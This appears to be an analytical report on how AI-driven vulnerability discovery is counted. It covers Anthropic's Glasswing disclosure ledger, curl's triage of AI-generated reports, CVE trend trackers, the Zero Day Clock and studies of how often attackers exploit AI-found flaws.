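The closest outside scrutiny has come from VulnCheck, whose researcher Patrick Garrity compared the ledger with other public records in articles in June, September and November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of these articles, so it has a commercial reason to question a free competitor. Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's November figures against the dashboard and found them accurate, but disagreed with VulnCheck's interpretation.

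In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported simple omissions. The ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 with identifiers. It gave CVE numbers for only 14 flaws, though every listed flaw had one. It also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD operating system flaw that was the only CVE Anthropic named when it launched Glasswing. Ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. Anthropic has corrected some of this, and its list now includes the FreeBSD flaw.

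The totals still didn't match in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger and 70 in Anthropic's separate list of CVEs. For GitHub advisories, the counts were 77 and 49. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and some entries had publication dates well before they became visible to readers. Using those dates to measure how quickly Anthropic publishes flaws would therefore make it look faster than it was.

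Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the patch dates may be wrong, since Anthropic now has a procedure for correcting them. But if most of the 18 cases are real, they are useful evidence of rediscovery. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws at the time, so roughly one in eleven of those would have been fixed before Anthropic's report arrived. This rate doesn't measure how often attackers find the same flaws. Garrity's June article also mentions a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

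### Why 629 patches became 217

The largest mismatch is between the 629 patched flaws on the dashboard and the 217 entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the ledger down as follows.

| Ledger status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Awaiting a report | 193 |
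| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Cornelißen reads the 217 as part of the 629, which is very likely right. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed". "Fixed" most likely means that maintainers have patched the flaw and Anthropic has published its details. The other 412 would then be patched flaws that the ledger still lists as reported.

Anthropic normally waits up to 45 days after a patch before it publishes the full details, which explains only some of the gap. The dashboard already counted 421 patched flaws when Garrity wrote on 8 September. By 2 November, 55 days later, the 45-day wait had ended for all of them, but the ledger listed only 217 as fixed. Unless Anthropic removed many of the 421 as duplicates, it was late in publishing about 200 of them. That fits its admission in November that it had missed its own 90-day deadline for some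 serious flaws.

This difference undermines one of VulnCheck's main criticisms. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. The 15 is the increase in ledger entries marked "fixed", while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period. Patching was slow relative to the number of new findings, but much faster than VulnCheck suggests.

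VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most reveal little more than a hash, some dates and a severity rating. Poireault wrongly describes the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, when most of them went directly to maintainers without an independent check. Both mistakes are easy to make because the page has three lists, two counts of fixes and an unusual meaning of "disclosed".

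Anthropic's dashboard may undercount the CVE numbers that resulted from its work. VulnCheck searched CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux code changes and attributed 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, compared with 230 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's count may include flaws that Anthropic's staff found outside this programme.

### Duplicates and corrections

The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 in September to 1,654 in November. (VulnCheck's article also gives 1,670, but the ledger adds up only with 1,654.) VulnCheck took the jump as proof of its earlier warning that other people would find and fix these flaws while Anthropic held on to them.

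The ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else already knew about the bug, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead. The 1,654 duplicates therefore show that Claude often found the same bug more than once and that Anthropic was slow to notice. They are not evidence that outsiders rediscovered the bugs.

That delay created extra work for maintainers. Anthropic explains that its totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements fell between 2 October and 2 November because many findings it had already reported turned out to be duplicates. In early October, as Poireault notes, Anthropic had counted nearly 5,000 unverified reports sent directly to maintainers, but by November that total was 3,225. If duplicates account for most of the drop, about a third of the unverified reports repeated a bug that Anthropic had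 already sent to maintainers. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is therefore stronger than its claim about rediscovery.

Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the drop, since outsiders could hardly have worked out the cause. But the correction also means that the earlier totals cannot be compared directly with the later ones. The May and August totals probably include duplicates Anthropic had not yet recognised, so the number of distinct flaws reported has grown faster since then than the totals suggest. Anthropic could make the dashboard a more useful barometer by recalculating the old snapshots under the new rules. It could also show what share of each month's reports maintainers patched within 90 days, which would remove the distortion from recent reports.

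### Who decides how severe a flaw is

Garrity's September audit found that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. For example, the same overflow could be critical in a server that reads files from strangers and minor in a tool that developers run on their own files.

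The outside firms agree with Claude much more closely. They gave the same rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both rated. Claude rated 77% of these findings critical or high, and the firms 76%. They disagreed mainly over which flaws were critical, with the firms accepting only 170 of the 302 that Claude had put in that category. Anthropic says the firms consider each project's context, but if so, they reach very different conclusions from the people who run the projects. One possible reason is that the firms see Claude's rating before choosing their own and stay close to it.

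The two comparisons cover different sets of flaws, so the gap between firms and maintainers could be smaller than it looks. Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a lower rating makes their software look safer and can soon give them a longer disclosure window. Garrity notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS answers behind any of the ratings. Those answers would show whether Claude and the maintainers disagree about how an attacker would reach the flaw or how much damage an attack would do. Readers can at least filter the dashboard's counts by assessor, and anyone claiming "thousands of critical flaws" needs to specify whose assessments they are using.

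### Five findings in curl, and then 45

The curl project offers a rare look at how maintainers judge these findings. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that the reports were better than ever.

In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent Stenberg the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg was more positive about the rest of the report, which described about twenty other bugs clearly and with hardly any false alarms. He concluded that Mythos was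 no great advance on other AI tools, which had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. Because those fixes had removed many of the easier bugs before the Mythos scan, the five findings are a poor guide to what Mythos would find in a project that nobody had scanned.

A much larger test followed in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, the service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that want them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, but curl was struggling to do so. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), published two weeks before the first results arrived, described all of curl's key maintainers as overloaded.

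On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium. Stenberg posted each one publicly over several days, so outsiders can read the reports and the maintainers' decisions. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
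| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck's audit used an earlier count, when curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports, accepted six and not yet decided on nine.

By curl's standard, 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities. But 41 of the 45, or 91%, identified a real problem in the code, which is close to the 94.2% on the dashboard. The 11% and the 94.2% can both be right because the firms and curl distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities differently. Curl had also recently raised its threshold and now dismisses unlikely attacks that it might once have accepted. Stenberg found the reports to be of high quality but too long, with bugs far too readily classed as vulnerabilities. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

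The 45 reports arrived three days after the latest dashboard update, so they aren't in its totals yet. By 18 November, curl's maintainers had fixed about 30 of the problems. If Anthropic counts each of those as a patched vulnerability, the next update will show about six times as many vulnerabilities from this batch as curl recognises.

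## Trackers built from public vulnerability records

Outsiders can't count the flaws that Anthropic and other finders still keep private, so most other disclosure barometers use public CVE records. Anyone building one must choose a source, which organisations to count, which date to use for each flaw, when to credit AI, and a baseline. Depending on these choices, the same month can show a fivefold increase or less than a doubling.

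These trackers cover flaws in all kinds of software. Most were built to find out whether AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, and they reveal little about flaws in AI systems. Attacks on AI systems made up about half a percent of the 128,000 records that Maugeri sorted, so even a tenfold increase in those records would add less than 5% to the total.

### Which organisations count

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) is an online explorer that counts CVE records by month of publication. It uses the CNA's severity rating if there is one, and otherwise someone else's. It gives separate counts for 21 organisations that make widely used software and have published at least 50 records since 2020. Seventeen are large vendors such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the other four are Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL.

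Epoch AI (2026) reports that these 21 organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity records in June 2026. That was more than three times their highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In July they published about 2,500. The explorer also has monthly figures for every CNA, and these rose much less.

| High and critical records | Highest month before the announcement | June 2026 | July 2026 |
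|---|---|---|---|
| 21 organisations | about 490 | about 1,550 (3.2 times) | about 2,500 (5.1 times) |
| All CNAs | 2,926 | 4,125 (1.4 times) | 5,421 (1.9 times) |

Epoch AI limits its analysis to the 21 to keep out noisy submissions from less reputable sources. But about half of them, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Mozilla, had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The group is therefore better suited to detecting an early effect of AI than to describing software in general.

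Even these organisations can change how they report. Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions, which raised its counts without any change in the software. Past totals also change as CNAs add and amend ratings. Epoch AI first put June's total at more than 3.5 times the earlier high, then found additional severe records from 2025, which raised that high from about 440 to 490.

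Missing ratings distort longer comparisons much more. In March 2022, 65% of records had no usable severity score, compared with 2% in March 2026. Between those two months, the number of records grew 2.9 times, while the number rated high or critical grew 7.8 times. Much of the increase in high and critical ratings must come from scoring a larger share of records.

The rise has continued since July. All CNAs together published 7,815 records in June, 12,252 in August and 17,223 in November. The number rated high or critical fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, but 1,493 of November's records had no rating yet, 627 more than in October. The fall may disappear once those records have ratings.

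*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, by the security company Empirical Security, tests each of the 100 most prolific CNAs separately and criticises people who pick a set of CNAs, add up their counts and declare an AI spike. Its model lets the growth rate change at particular dates, but adds a change only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Only 24 of the 100 had clearly accelerated in the previous 18 months. For all CNAs combined, the model dates the acceleration to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

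The study appears to date from around June 2026, so it misses the steepest months. It also gives a small CNA the same weight as GitHub, and 24 organisations could easily publish most of the records. Empirical Security acknowledges that some CNAs, such as Oracle, don't publish monthly. It also acknowledges that the model assumes exponential growth, so it can't predict future numbers well.

### Which forecast to compare with

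FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. In February it predicted a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared that forecast with the first four months of the year. CNAs had published 20,293 records, 46.3% more than expected, and a new model raised the forecast for the year to 65,632. But Gamblin measured both changes against a February figure of 43,757, not 59,427, and doesn't explain the difference. SecurityBrief US reported the 46.3% next to the 59,427 median, as if it had been measured against that figure.

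Spreading the median of 59,427 over the months in the same proportions gives about 18,800 records by the end of April. The overshoot against that figure would have been about 8%, and the new forecast would have been a 10% increase instead of 50%.

The new forecast was far too low. It predicted 5,593 records for November, about a third of the actual number, and by September CNAs had already passed its full-year total. By 5 December they had published about 109,300 records. At November's pace, the total will exceed FIRST's original range around 20 December. That range was too wide to help companies much with planning, but it was more accurate than the more precise update.

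The choice of source matters less for the 2026 CVE totals. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's count had passed 100,000. VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The two counts differ by less than 3%, and both are about double the 2025 total.

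Explanations for the early overshoot also differed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed it mostly to AI tools that find flaws, while Gamblin attributed it to changes in cataloguing. Between January and April, GitHub published 4,313 records, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had only a GitHub identifier. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 records to 837. By Gamblin's account, software had not become less secure, and growth would level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories.

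A GitHub employee instead called the company's increase a "systemic shift" in reporting, saying that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. The two explanations can both be partly right, and the dates on GitHub's advisories would show how much each contributed. If most of the new CVE numbers went to advisories from earlier years, Gamblin was right about the spring. Growth hasn't levelled off since then, so cataloguing old advisories is a much weaker explanation for the autumn.

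### One month, two conclusions

In May 2026, two security companies drew nearly opposite conclusions from CVE records. Barracuda's security chief found little sign of the predicted surge in CVEs, while VulnCheck found that several suppliers' CVE counts had more than doubled.

| Tracker | Date | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Hype Index (Barracuda) | 12 May | All records and AI credits, against predictions of a surge | 94 out of 100, meaning little change |
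| VulnCheck's supplier counts | Mid-May | Each supplier's records so far in 2026, against the same period of 2025 | Chrome up 563%, at least five others up more than 100% |

*The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) combines two scores. One compares the rate of new CVE records since 1 April with a normal level and with the average predicted surge. The other compares a target of 12.8% with the share of records since 2 February that credit a language model. The index is the square root of their product. A result near 100 means the predictions look overstated, so each score must start at 100 and fall as its prediction comes true.

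Of the roughly 18,500 records published since 2 February, fewer than 200, or about 1%, credited a language model. If the score for these credits falls evenly from 100 at zero to 0 at the target, it stood at about 92, and the volume score must have been about 96. If a surge in records then cut the volume score to 20 while credits stayed rare, the index would fall to 43. The index can therefore register a surge in reported flaws even if nobody credits AI.

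The volume score is harder to reproduce. In January, Barracuda expected 55,000 to 60,000 records for the year. CNAs published 5,649 in April, an annual rate of about 69,000, already well above that estimate. A score near 96 would therefore need a higher normal level or a very large predicted surge, and Kjoelen gives a figure for neither. The formula also leaves out days without records but still multiplies by 365. If CNAs published nothing on Sundays, the annual rate would be 17% too high and the index too low.

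VulnCheck counted CVE records by supplier, and *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports increases of 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. Garrity left out suppliers with few CVE records, including curl and the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was up only 37%. Garrity considers the increases consistent with AI-assisted discovery but warns that AI may not explain all of them and that the surge may be temporary.

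Both results could be right because these suppliers publish a small share of all records. In Gamblin's figures for January to April, Chrome went from 52 records to 252 and Mozilla from 73 to 176. Together they added 303, about 1.5% of the total. Over the same months Patchstack, which records flaws in WordPress plug-ins, published 1,391 fewer. The increase was large for the Chrome and Mozilla teams but would barely change a count of all records.

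The two trackers also used different measures. The count of all records from January to April was up 27% on the previous year, which is a large increase by ordinary standards but small compared with a predicted surge. VulnCheck's supplier counts gave the better early warning, since the November total was nearly six times that of November 2025. But comparing many suppliers and highlighting the largest increases will produce some impressive figures in any year, especially where the starting number is as low as 52.

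### Crediting AI

Only about 1% of records credit AI. In an early search, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited its researchers, ten came from outside collaborations, and one named Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's November total for Anthropic was much larger, but still only about 0.5% of the year's records, according to Cornelißen. Yet Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". He could be right, because most people who use AI to find flaws don't work for Anthropic and don't have to mention their tools, but too few records credit AI for anyone to confirm his claim from them.

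The credits also follow no standard format. A search for "OpenAI" in GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, a list of the names in public advisories, returns 27 different entries. Many are employees or teams, one is a full sentence in which Red Hat thanks a researcher, and another is "openai/gpt-5.5-cyber-preview (reasoning level: high)". A tracker that searched for company names would include flaws that OpenAI's staff might have found by hand, while one that searched for model names would find that last entry, which appears on four advisories, but miss most of the others.

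Even an honest finder may not know how to record AI's role. Garrity reports that Naveen Sunkavally found an exploitable flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". In a yes-or-no field for AI use, this flaw would have the same entry as one that a researcher found alone and then asked a chatbot to describe.

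Counting records can also understate what AI found. According to Gamblin, an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla patched in Firefox 150. Mozilla published only 176 CVE records for all its products from January to April, so many of those bugs evidently shared a record or never got one. Anthropic's dashboard avoids this problem for the company's own findings, but only because Anthropic knows what its models did. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies could help a little, since records those companies number themselves would be easy to identify, but it wouldn't cover everyone else who uses their models.

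Some trackers therefore infer AI's effect from timing. Epoch AI marks the announcement of Mythos on its graph, just before the steepest rise. This is suggestive, but OpenAI released two models at about the same time, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a more specialised cyber model on 7 May. Partners had been using Mythos before the announcement, so some of its findings could have appeared in March. Others may have taken months to emerge, because a flaw reported in April under a 90-day window could stay private until July. Epoch AI also points out that publicity about AI may have led more people to look for bugs, including people who would have found them without the new models.

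A better test would divide Epoch AI's 21 organisations into those that had early access to Mythos and those that didn't, then compare how much each group's counts rose. A much larger rise in the first group would be fairly good evidence that access mattered, though not conclusive, because companies that joined Glasswing may have planned a major search for bugs anyway. Estimating how much of the increase a particular model caused requires some control of this kind. The case that AI in general caused the increase is stronger, because the monthly total tripled between April and November and nobody has proposed another cause that could explain a rise of that size.

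### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock tracks how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created it, and many well-known security specialists have endorsed it. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the clock includes only flaws with a confirmed attack, about 1.5% of those published since 2018. For each one, it subtracts the record's NVD publication date from the date of the first known attack, so a negative result means the attack came first. It then groups the flaws by the year in their CVE numbers.

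| Year in the CVE number | Flaws | Median gap | Attacked by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 days | 23% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 34% |
| 2024 | 620 | half a day | 48% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 days | 68% |

These figures come from Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* (May 2026). The press focused on the mean and the clock's projections. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) repeated a prediction that the gap would fall to an hour in 2027 and eventually to a minute.

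The most detailed criticism is *Zero Day Clock* by Jericho (2026), who works on VulnDB, a commercial database with its own exploitation data. Jericho pointed out in March that one page of the Zero Day Clock site defined the gap as ending with a confirmed attack, while another defined it as ending with the release of an exploit. The two can be months apart. In February, the site had even counted the creation of a sample exploit on GitHub as the end of the gap. By May it required a confirmed attack for every flaw, though it still used the dates of published exploit code for 19% of them, mainly older ones where it lacked a better date.

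The start date is also unreliable, because the NVD may publish a record long after the flaw became public. Suppose the image library's maintainers announced their flaw on 20 April, attackers first used it on 27 April, and the NVD published its record on 4 May. Users had a week's warning, but the clock would record minus seven days and count the flaw as a zero-day. Jericho cites an extreme case in which a flaw in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Jericho believes such errors explain why the clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. The May figures still imply nearly 300.

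The clock may also date attacks in the early years too late. CISA started its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021. If attackers used a flaw the day after its publication in June 2018, the catalogue could not have listed it for more than three years, and the clock might treat that listing as the first attack. CISA supplies only 7% of the clock's dates, but VulnCheck, which supplies 74%, was also founded in 2021. Part of the fall from 771 days therefore probably reflects better record-keeping. The catalogues are still adding older flaws. VulnDB's list grew from 4,123 exploited flaws in January 2025 to 7,014 in April 2026, when CISA listed 1,559 and VulnCheck 4,757. Jericho (2026) says in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* that many of VulnDB's additions were old.

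The gaps for the latest years look too short for the opposite reason. By mid-May, a flaw published in April 2026 could not have a gap of more than six weeks. The clock's site includes this caveat. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, gives a later average of minus 23 hours and argues that an incomplete year can pull the average towards zero but can't make it negative.

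That argument is wrong. If attackers use three of ten flaws 10 days before publication, three on the day and four 100 days afterwards, the true average is plus 37 days. But a month after publication, only the first six attacks are known, and their average is minus 5 days. The early attacks are real, but the average is negative only because the later ones are missing. A fairer comparison would treat 2024 and 2026 alike by counting only attacks within, say, 60 days of publication and leaving out any flaw published less than 60 days ago.

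The way the clock groups flaws may matter just as much. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to Cornelißen. That figure probably includes older flaws that attackers first used in 2026, while the clock's median of zero covers only flaws numbered in 2026. A security team that patched only new flaws because of the clock would remain vulnerable to attacks on older ones.

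## How disclosure rules change what defenders see

When a finder shortens its disclosure window, it publishes the same flaws sooner, so the number made public each month rises temporarily. Anyone who uses the monthly count to measure discovery will think that discovery has surged. Other reporting habits distort figures in similar ways, including those on how often attackers use flaws that AI finds.

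### A surge without new discoveries

Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws on the first day of every month, and maintainers fix none of them before the deadline. The deadline is three months after the report for flaws reported through December, and one month for those reported from January on.

| Month | Published under the old window | Published under the new window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 (reported in October) | 0 | 100 |
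| February | 100 (reported in November) | 100 (reported in January) | 200 |
| March | 100 (reported in December) | 100 (reported in February) | 200 |
| April | 0 | 100 (reported in March) | 100 |

Publications double in February and March, although the finder discovers 100 flaws a month throughout. The number of reported flaws that are private at any time falls from 300 to 100, and the 200 released are the extra publications. Lengthening the disclosure delay from one month to three would have the opposite effect. Monthly publications would be 100, 0, 0 and 100, and outsiders might conclude that the finder had stopped finding flaws.

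Anthropic's change on 1 January 2027 works the same way, because Anthropic is keeping the old deadlines for reports already in progress. A flaw reported on 31 December can stay private until 31 March, while a critical flaw reported a day later reaches its deadline on 31 January. Between 31 January and 31 March, critical and high-severity flaws will come due under both the old and new deadlines. For lesser flaws, which get 45 days under the new policy, the overlap starts on 15 February. Anthropic's overdue reports, which it plans to publish under the new policy, may add to the jump.

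The real jump will probably be less sharp, mainly because maintainers fix some flaws early and Anthropic doesn't wait for the deadline to publish those. If maintainers fixed 40 of every 100 flaws after exactly one month, the totals would be 100, 160, 160 and 100. Fourteen-day extensions would spread publications out further, and the new limits don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. The number of reports also varies from month to month. If the shorter deadline leads maintainers to work faster, some flaws will become public even earlier, but users will benefit from the faster fixes.

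The jump should be easy to see on Anthropic's dashboard but very hard to see in the CVE totals. VulnCheck attributes an average of 63 CVE records a month to Anthropic, so doubling that number would add about 0.4% to the 17,223 records published in November. The total would jump only if many finders shortened their disclosure windows at about the same time.

Counting flaws by the month they were reported removes the false surge, because every month then has 100. But outsiders can't complete a month's count until its disclosure window closes, unless the finder also publishes the number of private reports.

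### Unfinished follow-up, batches and duplicates

A raw patch rate is the number of flaws fixed so far divided by the number reported so far, including those reported last week. Suppose maintainers fix 30% of reports within one month, 60% within two and 80% within three, and never fix the rest. A finder sends them 100 reports at the start of each month from January to June. By the end of June they have fixed 410 of the 600, or 68%. If the finder had sent 200 reports in May and 400 in June, maintainers working at the same speed would have fixed 560 of 1,000, or 56%.

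The maintainers work equally fast in both cases, but they look slower when the finder speeds up. The patch rate among reports at least three months old is 80% in both cases, so it is a much better measure of how they perform.

Updating a tracker in batches can make steady work look like a standstill followed by a rush. If a finder records 100 entries a month but posts them every third month, readers see 0, 0 and then 300 new entries. Anthropic's ledger had 1,611 entries when it opened on 22 May. Garrity found that it received no update until early September, when it had 2,736. In between, The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) described it as "the ledger that stopped growing". The published count had stopped growing, but that was weak evidence about how many flaws Claude was finding.

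Large software companies cause similar jumps. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web. A monthly graph puts all 1,449 in July, though Oracle must have found many of them earlier.

Duplicate reports affect both the total and the patch rate. Suppose a model scans the same code twice and the finder sends 100 reports that cover only 70 different bugs. If maintainers fix 35 of those bugs, they have fixed half, but a tracker that counts each fix once against all 100 reports will show a patch rate of 35%. If the finder removes the 30 duplicates a month later and adds 50 new reports, the total rises by only 20. The same thing happened to Anthropic's totals in the autumn, on a larger scale.

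Fixing flaws without publishing advisories makes a vendor appear to have fewer flaws than it does. If two vendors each fix 40 flaws, and one publishes 40 advisories and the other 10, the more open vendor appears to have four times as many flaws. A buyer who prefers the vendor with fewer CVE records may therefore be rewarding it for disclosing less. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and notes that some have released a fix without one.

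Severity ratings can change both how many flaws are counted and when. Suppose Claude rates 100 flaws high and the maintainers rate 40 of them medium. A graph of high-severity flaws will show 100 or 60, depending on whose ratings it uses. Because Anthropic generally defers to maintainers, those 40 will also get the longer window from January, which may move them into the next month's total.

### VulnCheck's study of AI-found flaws

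Counts of exploited flaws should be closer to what defenders care about. Garrity (July 2026) asked in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* whether the growing number of published flaws had led to more attacks, and whether attackers were especially likely to use flaws that AI had found.

VulnCheck keeps its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities, separate from CISA's, and adds a flaw when it has evidence of a real attack. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and 79 different sources were each the first to report at least one attack. VulnCheck also runs "canaries", real machines with known flaws that it leaves open to attackers, and saw attacks on these machines using 61 of the 495 flaws.

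Garrity drew the AI discoveries from a personal list of CVE records that credit Anthropic and from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with AI's help. Of the 1,061 flaws in the combined data, 14 (1.3%) were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Garrity compared this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that attackers are no more likely to use a flaw because AI found it.

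The comparison is weaker than it looks. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The overall 1.4% is the 495 flaws added to the list divided by the number of CVE records published in the same six months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so the figure isn't the share of new flaws that attackers used. Without those 148, the ratio is about 1%. Most AI-found flaws are probably recent, so attackers may be using them slightly more often than other new flaws, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

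The study's count also ended on 30 June, before many of the flaws it was meant to examine became public. Even flaws reported when Project Glasswing launched in April were still within their 90-day disclosure window. The count could therefore include Glasswing findings only if someone published them early, usually because maintainers had fixed them.

Even after a flaw is made public, it takes time to learn whether attackers are using it, because an attack has to happen, someone has to notice it, and the victim or a security company has to report it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the study, breaks down the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack.

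| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

If AI-found flaws follow the 2026 pattern, watching each one for a month after publication would catch only about 39% of those that attackers eventually use. The count of 14 is therefore likely to grow, even if attackers use none of the AI-found flaws published after June.

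The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old. Garrity takes the fall as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but the share of flaws with evidence of an attack within a month barely changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Within that first month, attacks did move from before publication to after it. VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws in the 1–31 day group in six months, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

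Some of the fall in the median time from publication to attack could come from an increase in the number of new flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 10 of each year's flaws within a month of publication and another 10 a year later, so that each year has 10 quick attacks and 10 slow ones. If the number of flaws published doubles and attackers exploit the same share as before, the following months will have 20 quick attacks but still only 10 slow ones, because the slow ones use flaws from the previous year, and the median will fall even though attackers are no faster.

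Later figures haven't changed the general picture. By 9 November, attackers had used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic (0.45%), compared with one of 126 (0.79%) in July. Attackers have had less time to use the newer findings, so the lower percentage isn't evidence that those findings are safer. Cornelißen reports from VulnCheck's data that the exploited share across all flaws was still about 1.4% in mid-November.

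At least one more case followed. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 25 November that attackers were using a critical flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

### Google's study

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, compares the number of flaws disclosed each month with the number that attackers used. It covers January 2025 to August 2026, including two months that VulnCheck's study does not cover.

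| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Exploited flaws | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January–August 2026) |
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | about 10.5 | about 18 |
| Exploited before a patch, monthly average | 8 | 11 |

Exploitation therefore rose by about two-thirds, faster than in VulnCheck's data. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, had been used in an attack that Google knew of. Like VulnCheck's figure, this percentage will rise as evidence of older attacks appears. It can also fall while attacks increase, because the number of disclosures has grown so quickly.

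In an earlier report, Google defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was publicly available, and warned that its totals can change as analysts discover past incidents. An n-day is a flaw that attackers use after the patch. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, including 22 in August. Without August, the average was about nine, close to the 2025 level. N-days rose from roughly 2.5 a month to 7.

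Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, because this is easier than finding new flaws, but its study doesn't prove it. VulnCheck found an increase in attacks soon after publication, which is consistent with Google's suggestion, but it didn't identify the attackers' tools either.

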